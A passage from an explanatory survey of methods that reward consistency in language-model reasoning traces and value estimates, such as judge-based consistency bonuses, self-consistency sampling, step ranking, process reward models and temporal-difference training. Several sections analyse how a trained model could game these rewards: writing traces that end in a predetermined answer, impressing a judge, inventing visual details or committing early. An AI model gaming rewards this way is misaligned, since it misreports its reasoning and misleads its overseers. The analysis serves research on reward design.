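Andrews proposes adding the largest guaranteed profit to a training loss as a penalty. The penalty covers every relation between the chosen events, so a model could not avoid it by passing only a few checks. Andrews would use it alongside other training signals, because a model whose probabilities are all consistent can still be badly wrong about the world.

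### Linear estimates with unpredictable errors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for conditions that would rule out more of these bad but consistent estimates. Its paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* concerns mathematical quantities that are too hard to compute exactly, including facts about how a neural network behaves. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, such as partial calculations, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π).

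One of ARC's examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. If an argument shows that the first digit is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5. If another shows that the second digit is 4, the estimate should return to 90.

ARC requires estimates to be linear, so that for any numbers a and b

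G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π)

For a company's accounts, this means that the residual is always zero, which is not enough on its own, as trace D showed.

The second requirement is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects its estimate to be 2 too low, it should already have added 2. ARC first expressed this as two conditions. Under iterated estimation, the estimator's current estimate must equal its prediction of what it would estimate with more arguments, a condition that Bayesian estimates also meet as evidence arrives. Under error orthogonality, its estimate of one quantity must not help predict the error in its estimate of another, if the second estimate had access to at least the same arguments. For example, if high revenue estimates tend to go with cost estimates that are too low, the estimator should already have used the revenue estimate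 to correct the cost estimate. The errors in revenue and costs may still be correlated, and so cancel in the profit estimate.

Both conditions involve asking the estimator about its own output, so an algorithm could satisfy them trivially by recognizing such questions and copying the required answer. ARC therefore tried a version that anyone can check from outside, which it calls accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors, multiplied by a chosen predictor, to average zero over a specified range of problems. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of a set of predictors, meets this condition.

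Finding the weights is difficult. ARC studied the average product of many correlated random variables, which equals a huge sum of simpler products. Even when two parts of that sum are easy to compute, finding the exact regression weights for combining them can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

Regression can also give unreasonable estimates. In a second problem, ARC estimated the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products that take one entry from each row and column. If no entry is negative, the permanent cannot be negative, but the regression estimate can be. A more natural formula avoids negative values for such tables but does not meet the accuracy condition.

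For these reasons, ARC rejected accuracy as a definition of unpredictable errors, but it left open what should replace it. It kept linearity and a rule that estimates must respect proofs, so if a quantity is proven not to be negative, its estimate can't be negative either. Together, these two conditions still allow estimators that behave unreasonably.

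## Rewarding agreement among the steps and with the answer

A program can compute how far numbers or probabilities are from satisfying a relation, but most of a trace is ordinary text, and no formula shows whether one sentence supports the next. To reward agreement in written traces, researchers therefore use a second model as a judge or have the model finish the same trace several times. Some methods compare the trace with the answer, others compare the steps with one another, and one changes the evidence and checks whether the response changes with it.

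### A bonus for answers that match their traces

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a model to choose the better of two responses to a question about an image. When they rewarded only the right choice, the model's reasoning often favored one response but its final answer was the other. If that answer was right, training reinforced the mismatch too. They added a bonus for consistency, using a second model to judge whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

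Many of the same researchers used this bonus again for a model that writes and runs code to crop images, rotate them or do calculations. The reward that Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give in *Thyme* is

r = R × (1 + 0.5C) + 0.5F

Here R is 1 if the answer is right, C is 1 if the judge finds that the answer follows from the trace, and F is 1 if the response has the required format. Because R multiplies C, the consistency bonus counts only when the answer is right. The table compares this gated reward with a simple sum, R + 0.5C + 0.5F, for responses in the required format.

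| Response | Gated reward | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer that matches the trace | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right answer that conflicts with the trace (trace C) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answer that matches the trace (trace D) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer that conflicts with the trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a question is too hard for the model and all four of its attempts are wrong, but two of the answers match their traces. With the gate, every attempt earns 0.5, so training has nothing to reinforce. With the simple sum, the two matching attempts earn 1.0 and the other two earn 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the matching attempts get an adjustment of +1 and the others get −1, the same adjustments they would get if the first two were right and the others wrong.

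The simple sum can also make a model less accurate on questions it could get right. Suppose its reasoning reaches the right answer 20 percent of the time, while a hunch that contradicts the reasoning is right 50 percent of the time. Ignoring the format bonus, an answer that follows the reasoning gets an average reward of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the hunch gets 0.5. With the gate, following the reasoning gets 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and the hunch still gets 0.5, so the more accurate answer gets the higher reward.

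Under either formula, though, the model can get an even higher reward, 0.75 with the gate and 1.0 without it, by keeping the hunch and writing a trace that ends in it. The judge would find no conflict, even though the trace had no influence on the answer.

*Thyme* tests the bonus fairly directly by comparing versions trained with different rewards. Adding the consistency bonus to the rewards for answers and format raised the average of seven test scores from 63.6 to 65.7. Six of the seven scores improved, but one, on a test of hallucination, fell from 58.2 to 56.7. *R1-Reward* gives no such figures and reports only that removing the bonus led to more hallucination and unstable evaluations. Its model's accuracy on one test rose from 64.8 to 71.9 percent during reinforcement learning, but two changes that stabilized the training account for part of that gain.

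In another version of Thyme, the same judge scored the logic and writing quality of the whole trace. This broader score also counted only when the answer was right, but the average result fell to 62.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the score being subjective and easy to "hack". Even when a model must answer correctly to earn the bonus, it can still learn to impress the judge.

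The consistency judge has a narrower task and so may be harder to exploit, but it receives only the answer and the last 500 characters of the trace. A model could earn a high reward by ending every trace with the answer, whatever came before. The average consistency reward rose from 0.15 to nearly 0.35 during training, but the same judge supplied the reward, so the increase cannot show whether the traces improved.

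### Agreement between several endings

Some methods need no judge. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, worked with multiple-choice questions about images, where a model can reason badly and still pick the right option. Their method keeps the first part of a trace (80 percent in one of the main settings), adds random noise to the image and has the model write several new endings. If N endings produce |A| different answers, the trace earns a bonus of

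c(N − |A|) / N

where c sets the weight. With four endings, four matching answers earn 0.75c and four different answers earn nothing.

The method assumes that a sound trace leads to one answer, while a faulty trace leads the model to guess. Four random guesses among four options would produce 2.7 different answers on average, which would earn a bonus of 0.32c. The researchers tested the first half of this assumption on traces they had checked by hand. Four new endings gave an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different answers per trace.

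The method adds the bonus whether or not the answer is right. If the part of the trace it keeps already contains a wrong conclusion, every ending may repeat that conclusion, which earns the trace the full bonus. Wrong answers often recurred in the similar test by Iwase and colleagues.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six tests after training with four reinforcement learning methods.

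| Method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% |

The bonus helped most with RLOO, which had done worst without it, scoring below the 58.6 percent reached by simple imitation of the correct answers. GRPO's gain depended on the settings. Under those that worked best for RLOO, GRPO scored 63.2 percent with the bonus, slightly less than without it. Wang and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best average score from each run, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

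With RLOO, each part of the method helped on its own. Using new endings for shortened traces raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding image noise raised it by 5.0. The extra sampling increased training time by 38 percent.

The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weak. People examined 100 right answers from each of the six tests and counted those with unfaithful reasoning. The average fell from 25.0 per 100 before training to 21.2 after training with the bonus. This difference of 23 cases in 600 is small enough that chance could explain it. The comparison is also with the model before training, so it does not separate the effect of the bonus from that of reinforcement learning in general.

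A model can raise its bonus by committing to an answer early, so that every ending repeats it, but not by writing text that appeals to a judge. The reward for correct answers limits the harm from early commitment. Training that rewards only majority agreement lacks this safeguard.

### Ranking the right answers

Answer-only training can make the mismatch between traces and answers worse. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning arrives at −11 but its final answer is 10, which earns the full reward because it is correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and had a judge check whether each trace supported its answer. Answer-only training raised accuracy from 49.0 to 53.6 percent, but nearly all the additional correct answers conflicted with their traces.

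Their remedy ranks the right answers to a question against one another. The model makes eight attempts, and a program discards the wrong ones. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, then sorts the remaining K attempts by the quality of their reasoning, allowing ties. If an attempt ranks above b others and ties with c others, its score is

s = (b + c/2) / (K − 1)

The method subtracts the average score, which is always one half, from each score and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a right answer. If four attempts are right, with one ranked first, two tied behind it and one last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers earn 0, so a coherent wrong answer never earns more than a right one, and the judge can only move reward from one right attempt to another. If all the right attempts share the same flaw, they tie and the ranking has no effect.

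The researchers compared this method with two others that add a separate score for each attempt. One averaged a PRM's ratings of the steps, and the other had gpt-oss-20b rate each trace from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over five tests.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers that conflict with the trace | Right answers that the trace supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
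| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer and PRM | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Answer and separate ratings | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Separate ratings alone produced two-thirds of the improvement over answer-only training, so most of it came from having a judge assess the reasoning at all. The remaining 2.4 points may not come from ranking itself. The formulas add the separate ratings to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a well-written wrong answer could earn nearly as much as a poorly reasoned right one. The ranking judge also receives the correct answer, while the rating judge's instructions don't include it. Comparing ranking with gated ratings under the same instructions would be a cleaner test.

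The judge's instructions cover gaps, invalid assumptions and calculation mistakes as well as consistency, so some of the higher accuracy may come from better mathematics. The effect on consistency is clearest for the 510 questions without answer options. Ranking and answer-only training both reached 44.7 percent accuracy on these, but the share of right answers that conflicted with their traces was 0.4 percent with ranking and 3.1 percent with answer-only training.

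When Jia, Zhang and Jiang repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the variance of the ranking reward was 38 percent lower than that of the separate ratings. Part of this reduction may be automatic, because the ranking method always gives wrong answers an auxiliary reward of zero.

The training questions mattered too. When the researchers trained the same model on GSM8K, which has no images, the share of right answers that conflicted with their traces fell from 1.9 to 1.2 percent on the same five image tests. So reinforcement learning does not always increase these conflicts.

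A model could exploit the judge by inventing visual details, because the judge receives no image and its instructions for separate ratings are to accept claims that could plausibly come from one. The judge that measured consistency sometimes wrongly reported a conflict when the trace described an option whose text appeared only in the image, or when the model revised an early answer with little explanation. A model that learned to state its conclusion more plainly would cause fewer of these errors without reasoning any better.

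### Contradictions between steps

Comparing the end of a trace with the answer misses conflicts inside the trace. In one failure that *Thyme* reports, the model had to find the type of machinery with the highest occupancy rate in a chart. It wrote that telehandlers were highest at 72.2 percent, "followed by" excavators at 78.8 percent, and answered "telehandlers". The answer matches the stated conclusion, but the figures contradict it.

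A scorer can learn to detect contradictions as a separate kind of error. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes PathFinder-PRM, which evaluates each step in two stages. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error and whether it is inconsistent with the question, earlier steps or established conditions. It makes both predictions at the same time so that neither can influence the other. It then takes the step and both predictions as input, estimates whether the step is correct and useful, and uses that estimate as the step's score.

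Most of the training data came from PRM800K, whose human labels mark a step as bad but don't give the reason. Pala and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors, and removed cases where people had marked a step as bad but the model found nothing wrong. The labels that distinguish mathematical errors from contradictions therefore come from a model rather than from people.

The table compares the full scorer with a version that predicts only whether a step has any error and a version that skips the first stage. The guided search figure is the share of problems that end in the right answer when the scorer picks the best of eight candidates for each next step.

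| Version | PRMBench, overall | PRMBench, contradictory steps | ProcessBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of error | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 48.3% |
| One kind of error | 67.3 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 45.4% |
| No first stage | 64.9 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 45.5% |

Looking for errors before scoring a step clearly helped the scorer detect contradictions. The version with a single error label detected them slightly better than the one with a separate label for contradictions, so the separate label did not help. The gain in guided search, from 45.4 to 48.3 percent, is also fragile because nearly all of it comes from two small contest sets, on which the full scorer led by about six problems in total. A majority vote over eight complete attempts reached 48.0 percent without any scorer.

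Adding about 50,000 traces from a weaker model to the human-labeled data improved error detection more than separating the two kinds of error did. The added data raised the ProcessBench score by 4.3 points, from 65.2 to 69.5, while the separation accounted for 2.5 points.

Pala and colleagues used their scorer to guide a search and did not train a model against it, so their results give little evidence of how well it would withstand a model learning to exploit it. A consistency label also might not catch errors that combine badly, as in trace A.

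### Reading the whole trace before judging a step

An ordinary PRM judges a step without seeing what follows. It sees the earlier steps but not its own verdicts on them, so it may contradict those verdicts. For each step, the scorer in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reads the question, the earlier steps with its verdicts on them, the step itself and the rest of the trace. It then writes an analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps answer the question. The analysis ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

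The researchers first trained the scorer to imitate a larger model's analyses of solutions containing deliberate errors. They then used reinforcement learning on difficult cases from PRM800K, with a reward for matching the correct verdict. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.9 on PRMBench and 74.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.7 and 69.5 for the larger PathFinder-PRM. GPRM also starts from a newer model and learns from a much stronger teacher, so the tests that remove parts of the input are more informative than this comparison. Those tests use the scorer from before reinforcement learning.

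| What the scorer reads | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| No later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| No earlier verdicts | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| Neither | 66.2 | 57.0 |

Later steps matter most on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error. They help the scorer tell a real error from a detour that the model goes on to use or correct. The scorer placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6 percent of cases without the later steps and in 15.7 percent with them. These comparisons may overstate the benefit if the researchers withheld the later steps from a scorer trained with them.

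Including the later steps in the scorer's input takes little extra computation when the trace is already complete. In guided search, however, the model must finish all eight candidates before the scorer can compare them, which increased the number of tokens by 72 percent. Accuracy rose from 48.6 to 55.0 percent. Because the scorer's input includes the rest of each candidate and its final answer, part of this gain may come from judging outcomes, much as a value estimate does. The gain was only 2.2 points when the scorer chose among eight complete attempts, where any scorer that reads to the end has access to the answers.

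The training data could encourage the same shortcut. PRM800K stops at the first error, so Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had a model continue each flawed trace and kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. A scorer trained on these traces could learn to mark a step wrong because the final answer is wrong. Using GPRM as a training reward would add another weakness, because the model being trained writes the later steps and could learn to add ones that confirm an earlier mistake. The reported experiments do not test this.

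### Comparing a step with other attempts

Step-level self-consistency optimization applies the idea behind majority voting to individual steps. It rewards a step for agreeing with other traces that the model samples for the same problem. This needs no step labels, but like voting, it does not check whether the steps in a trace are consistent with each other.

The profit example shows the risk. Suppose a model makes four attempts, and the reward for each estimate is the share of the other attempts that come within 3 of it.

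| Attempt | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Reward for each estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,009 | 972 | 37 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1,008 | 971 | 37 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 973 | 37 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 0 |

The first three attempts earn most of the reward even though they share errors that add up in the profit, while the fourth is exactly right and earns none. Rewarding agreement can also penalize a valid solution that takes an unusual route, because few other traces will contain its steps.

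A model can raise its reward by making its attempts more alike, even though there is no judge to fool. To attribute a gain in accuracy to step agreement, an experiment would also need a comparison with rewarding agreement on the final answer alone, since traces with the same steps usually reach the same answer.

### Requiring the response to change with the evidence

A model can pass all the checks so far by choosing an answer first and then writing a trace to fit it. E-Closure, which Chu and colleagues propose as a remedy for the local-global gap, tests whether one part of a response depends on another. It changes the evidence or the question and requires the affected step, trace or answer to change too.

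Their example question asks which film's director was born first, *Moonstruck* or *Please Give*. The answer is *Moonstruck*, because its director, Norman Jewison, was born in 1926, and Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. If an altered passage gave Jewison's birth year as 1970, the step that states it should change, and the answer should switch to *Please Give*. If the question instead asked which film came out first, the trace should use release dates.

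The training signal consists of paired preferences. In the altered version of the film question, a response that uses the new date and answers *Please Give* is better than one that keeps the old date, or one that states the new date and still answers *Moonstruck*. Each response might look acceptable beside the original passage, so the model learns from the comparison which parts have to change together, and it can't succeed in both versions by giving the same answer.

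Chu and colleagues report that E-Closure reaches 92.8 percent accuracy, with a trace reliability of 89.0 percent and a gap rate of 6.2 percent. These figures reflect the whole training process. Isolating the effect of the dependence requirement would require comparing E-Closure with the same model trained on the same altered questions but rewarded only for right answers, because practice with altered passages could by itself teach a model to read more carefully.

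Paired preferences are harder to exploit than a judge who sees one response, but a model could still exploit them. It could read Jewison's new year of birth, choose the film immediately and then write a matching trace. Its answer would change with the evidence, as required, without depending on the trace. Detecting this requires altering or shortening the trace while keeping the evidence the same, as Yu and colleagues do when they measure causal importance.

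The pairs also need changes that shouldn't affect the answer. If the altered passage gave Jewison's year of birth as 1930, the step should change but the answer should still be *Moonstruck*. A model trained only on changes that reverse the answer could learn to switch its answer whenever a date looked unfamiliar.

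## Agreement between successive estimates of success

A scorer can estimate a trace's chance of success after every step. These value estimates end at 1 or 0 once a program has checked the answer. The rules of probability determine how each estimate should relate to the next, so developers can train for agreement between them without a judge.

### The averaging rule and the temporal-difference error

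Suppose a model is about to take one of two steps. After the better step it will succeed 80 percent of the time, and after the worse one 30 percent. If it takes the better step 60 percent of the time, its chance of success now is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. In general, if Vₜ is the value after step t, then

Vₜ = E[Vₜ₊₁]

where the average covers all the next steps the model might take. This is the law of total probability applied to a trace as it unfolds.

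The temporal-difference (TD) error measures the gap on a single trace. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where R is the reward for the step and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and γ is 1, the TD error is Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ for every step before the last. At the end it is the outcome minus the last estimate.

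A single TD error is usually not zero, even when every estimate is exact, because each step gives new information about how the trace will end. In the example, the error is +0.20 after the better step and −0.30 after the worse one. Only the average has to be zero, and it is, since 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0. The residual of the rule is therefore the average TD error from a given point, and a method that pushes every single TD error toward zero also penalizes estimates for changing correctly in response to new information.

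Mathematicians call a series that obeys the averaging rule a martingale. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' stated beliefs obey this rule as they reason about forecasts, debatable opinions and whether a conference will accept a paper. A second model rated each belief from 0 to 1 at the start and end of the reasoning. The paper then fits a line that uses the starting belief to predict how much the belief changes. The averaging rule requires this line to have a slope of zero. If beliefs that start at 0.8 end at 0.9 on average, and those that start at 0.2 end at 0.1, the slope is 0.33.

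Across models and subjects, beliefs commonly moved further in the direction they already leaned. A positive slope could mean the first belief was too cautious or the last was too confident. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests overconfidence.

### Step rewards as differences of value estimates

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines a step's reward as the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it, which is the same quantity as the TD error. Rewarding the chance of success itself would give a step credit for the steps before it. A step that lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 would then earn a larger reward than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50.

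Setlur and colleagues measure progress by how often a different model, the prover, can finish the trace. If they used the success rate of the model being trained, the step rewards would change its weights in the same way as rewarding the final answer alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed after both good and bad steps. In their tests, search guided by progress was more than 8 percent more accurate than choosing among finished attempts with an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples and gained more than 6 percent in accuracy. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses this reward as a baseline.

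Progress is hard to measure by sampling, because a typical step changes the chance of success only slightly. The reward is then a small difference between two larger numbers, which invites catastrophic cancellation. Suppose the true values before and after a step are 0.60 and 0.62, and a prover writes n continuations from each point. The share that succeed has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the standard deviation of the estimated change is

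√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / n) = √(0.4756 / n)

| Continuations from each point | Standard deviation of the estimated change | Chance that a helpful step appears harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 17% |
| 4,800 | 0.01 | 2% |

With 16 continuations, the noise is more than eight times the true change of 0.02. Reducing the noise to 0.01 takes about 4,800 continuations from each point, or 96,000 for a trace of 20 steps. Serious mistakes are much easier to detect. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.10, the drop is about 3.5 times the noise even with 16 continuations.

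Noise in one estimate affects two rewards. If the estimate after step 5 is 0.1 too high, the reward for step 5 is 0.1 too high and the reward for step 6 is 0.1 too low.

Developers can reduce the noise by training a network on sampled estimates from many traces. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that sampled values can be too low, which leads a search to drop good partial solutions. A network might also make similar errors at neighboring points, because its inputs there are almost identical. If its errors were as large as those from 16 continuations but had a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the change would fall from 0.17 to 0.04. However, errors that cancel in the step reward also cancel in the TD error, so training for agreement would not remove them.

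### Training each estimate to match later ones

A network can learn values by comparing each estimate with the final outcome (Monte Carlo training) or with the next estimate (TD training). In the example with a current value of 0.60, the outcome is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.24. The next value is 0.80 or 0.30, with a variance of 0.06, so TD training needs about a quarter as many traces for the same precision. But if both possible next estimates are 0.1 too high, TD training will make the current estimate 0.1 too high as well. Comparing each estimate with one several steps later is a compromise between noise and this kind of bias.

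Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, train a PRM this way. With a lookahead of n steps, the target is

vₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ

The method limits the target to between 0 and 1, and the last step takes a label instead. If pₜ is the PRM's score, the loss is the average of

−[vₜ log pₜ + (1 − vₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

which is lowest when each score equals its target.

The step rewards weaken the link between successive estimates. In the published settings, r ranges from 1 to 2 for a step labeled correct and from −10 to 0 for one labeled incorrect, depending on the step's length. With a one-step lookahead, the target for a correct step is at least 1 before the limit applies, so the limit sets it to 1 regardless of the next estimate. The next estimate can matter only for incorrect steps with a reward above −1. If the code follows these formulas, the one-step version is close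 to ordinary training on step labels.

The scores became smoother. The average size of the TD error was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for an ordinary PRM, and a measure of how sharply scores change between neighboring steps fell from 0.333 to 0.274.

The effect on answers was smaller and less regular. When the PRMs chose among 1,024 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, the one-step version of TDRM picked a right answer 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for the ordinary PRM. The three-step version, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, reached 56.8 percent. With a second base model, TDRM scored 45.6 percent and the ordinary PRM 44.8 percent. Among 128 attempts, TDRM was 0.8 points better with the first base model and 1.2 points worse with the second.

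The reward for reinforcement learning combined the process reward model's (PRM's) score with a check of the final answer, and worked best with a weight of 0.2 on the PRM. Compared with the answer check alone, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 44.9 to 47.6 percent. Nearly all of that gain comes from four more right answers among the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Gains for other models ranged from 0.1 points for the smallest to 6.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary PRM combined with the answer check, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from temporal-difference (TD) training and how much from adding any PRM.

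### Lookahead and smoothness

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, applies the averaging rule to reward models that learn from people's choices between two responses. Ordinary training uses only the score at the end of each response, and the scores before that are close to noise. The method, temporally coherent reward modeling, trains the score at every token to predict the final score. If rₖ is the score after token k and r_K is the final one, it adds two terms to the usual loss on pairs:

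Lookahead: the sum of (rₖ − r_K)² over all earlier tokens

Smoothness: the sum of (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)² over all neighboring tokens

The lookahead term is a Monte Carlo target and the smoothness term is a TD target. In both, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. This matters for the smoothness term because the earlier score then minimizes squared error when it equals the average later score given the text so far. Applying this repeatedly, from the last step back to the first, makes every score the expected final score. If training adjusted both scores, the best value for each would instead be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

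Nikulkov tested the terms separately on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, measured on either the full responses or the first half of each. The last row comes from the main experiment, which used both terms.

| Added terms and weights | Accuracy, full response | Accuracy, first half | Average squared jump between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 |
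| Smoothness, 0.03 | 92.4% | 56.1% | 0.15 |
| Smoothness, 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 0.01 |
| Lookahead, 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% | 0.65 |
| Smoothness, 0.1, and lookahead, 0.01 | 92.5% | 84.7% | 0.06 |

At the weights used, a light smoothness term removed 98 percent of the jumps but improved accuracy on half-finished responses by less than 3 points. The lookahead term, which links intermediate scores directly to the final score, left jumps four times as large as the smoothness term did but improved that accuracy by 24.5 points. Smooth scores are therefore weak evidence of informative ones.

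With both terms, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent on half-finished responses but hardly changed on full responses (93.5 and 93.6 percent). A version trained only on whether final answers to mathematics problems were right scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method without step labels and 78.3 for a much larger PRM trained on step labels.

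Better scores partway through an answer did not lead to better final answers when Nikulkov used the method in PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that normally trains a separate value network alongside the reward model. A judge preferred the resulting model's answers 33.7 percent of the time and those of a model trained the usual way 34.3 percent, a difference well within chance. A version that used one frozen network as both the reward model and the value network cut peak memory by 27 percent and the time per training step by 19 percent, with similar scores from an independent reward model. The version in the judge's comparison saved as much memory but no time.

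The scores also follow the averaging rule only approximately. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be even higher. He and colleagues measure the same pattern, but Nikulkov attributes it to the network making too little use of the text it has already processed.

### Stronger agreement where the next word is predictable

The smoothness term treats every token alike, although some tokens carry far more information than others. The averaging rule suggests a better weighting, based on each token's probability. Suppose the current value is 0.60 and the next token has a probability of 0.95. The other tokens contribute between 0 and 0.05 to the average, so the value after the likely token must be between about 0.58 (0.55/0.95) and 0.63 (0.60/0.95). If the next token had a probability of only 0.3, the value after it could be anything from 0 to 1.

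Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, build this into a reward model. A separate language model supplies P, the probability of each next token. If aₖ is the score after token k, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the added loss for the preferred response is the sum over neighboring tokens of

−P × [aₖ log aₖ₋₁ + aₖ₋₁ log aₖ]

Training treats the scores outside the logarithms as fixed weights. For the rejected response, 1 − a replaces a. The total loss weights this term by 0.1 and the usual loss on pairs by 0.9.

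The formula raises every score in a preferred response and lowers every score in a rejected one. It gives more weight to a change when the token was likely and the neighboring score is already high in a preferred response or low in a rejected one. With a token probability of 0.9 and a neighboring score of 0.8, the weight is 0.72, but it is only 0.08 if the token probability is 0.1. The formula doesn't measure the gap between two scores, so they come to agree indirectly, as neighboring scores move in the same direction.

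On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the average rose from 73.0 to 75.8 percent with 40,000 training examples and from 73.2 to 75.7 percent with 400,000. Most of the gain came from weighting by the neighboring score, without which the average was 73.5 percent. Removing the token probabilities, the part that follows most directly from the averaging rule, lowered the average by 0.6 points, to 75.2 percent.

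The reward model had less effect on the answers people would see. Zhou and colleagues used it to train a small language model, which they compared with one trained on the original reward model's choices. A third model scored both language models' answers to about 500 prompts. The one trained with the new reward model won 50.6 percent of the comparisons and lost 47.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the new reward model was used to choose among several attempts at MATH problems, average accuracy rose from 12.6 to 13.3 percent with one set of attempts and from 46.7 to 48.6 percent with another.

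### Estimates that agree and are all wrong

Suppose half of a model's traces end in a right answer, but a scorer gives 0.70 at every point in every trace. Successive estimates agree perfectly, and all the TD errors before the last step are zero. As with other residuals, only the errors remain (eₜ is the error in Vₜ):

E[Vₜ₊₁] − Vₜ = E[eₜ₊₁] − eₜ

An error shared by all the estimates in a trace does not affect rewards for progress, because it also cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the next. It does affect a search that compares different traces. If a confident-sounding but mistaken approach scores 0.8 throughout and a plain but sound one scores 0.6 throughout, the search will keep the mistaken one.

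Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, make this objection about reinforcement learning in general. The Bellman equation is the averaging rule with rewards and a discount included, and the Bellman error is how much a set of estimates violates it. The paper argues that this error is a poor stand-in for value error, the distance between the estimates and the true values.

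One of its examples uses a discount of 0.99. If every estimate is 1 too high, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, the expected size of the Bellman error is 1, although the estimates are no less accurate. The Bellman error is also 1 if every estimate is 100 too high. An average Bellman error of 1 can therefore occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

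Missing data causes a separate problem, because infinitely many wrong value estimates can then have zero Bellman error. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the data include a move from one state to a second but nothing that happens afterward. If both true values are zero, a network can still give the first state any value C and the second C/0.99, and the Bellman error on the data will be exactly zero.

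Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems in five simulated robot tasks. They compared a method that minimizes the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the later estimate fixed while it adjusts the earlier one. The table shows results for the humanoid robot, with value error given as a fraction of the average true value. The noisy data come from a policy that often departs from the one being evaluated.

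| Method | Data | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimization | From the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | From the policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Direct minimization | Noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, direct minimization had a Bellman error about 7,000 times smaller but a value error six times larger. Direct minimization can lower the Bellman error by moving the later estimate toward the earlier one, which doesn't necessarily make either estimate more accurate.

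TDRM and Nikulkov's method both hold the later score fixed, so they resemble fitted Q-evaluation. Nikulkov reports that accuracy on full responses fell faster when both scores could change in the lookahead term, but the paper's detailed figures show the reverse for most weights. The evidence from language models on this point is therefore unclear.

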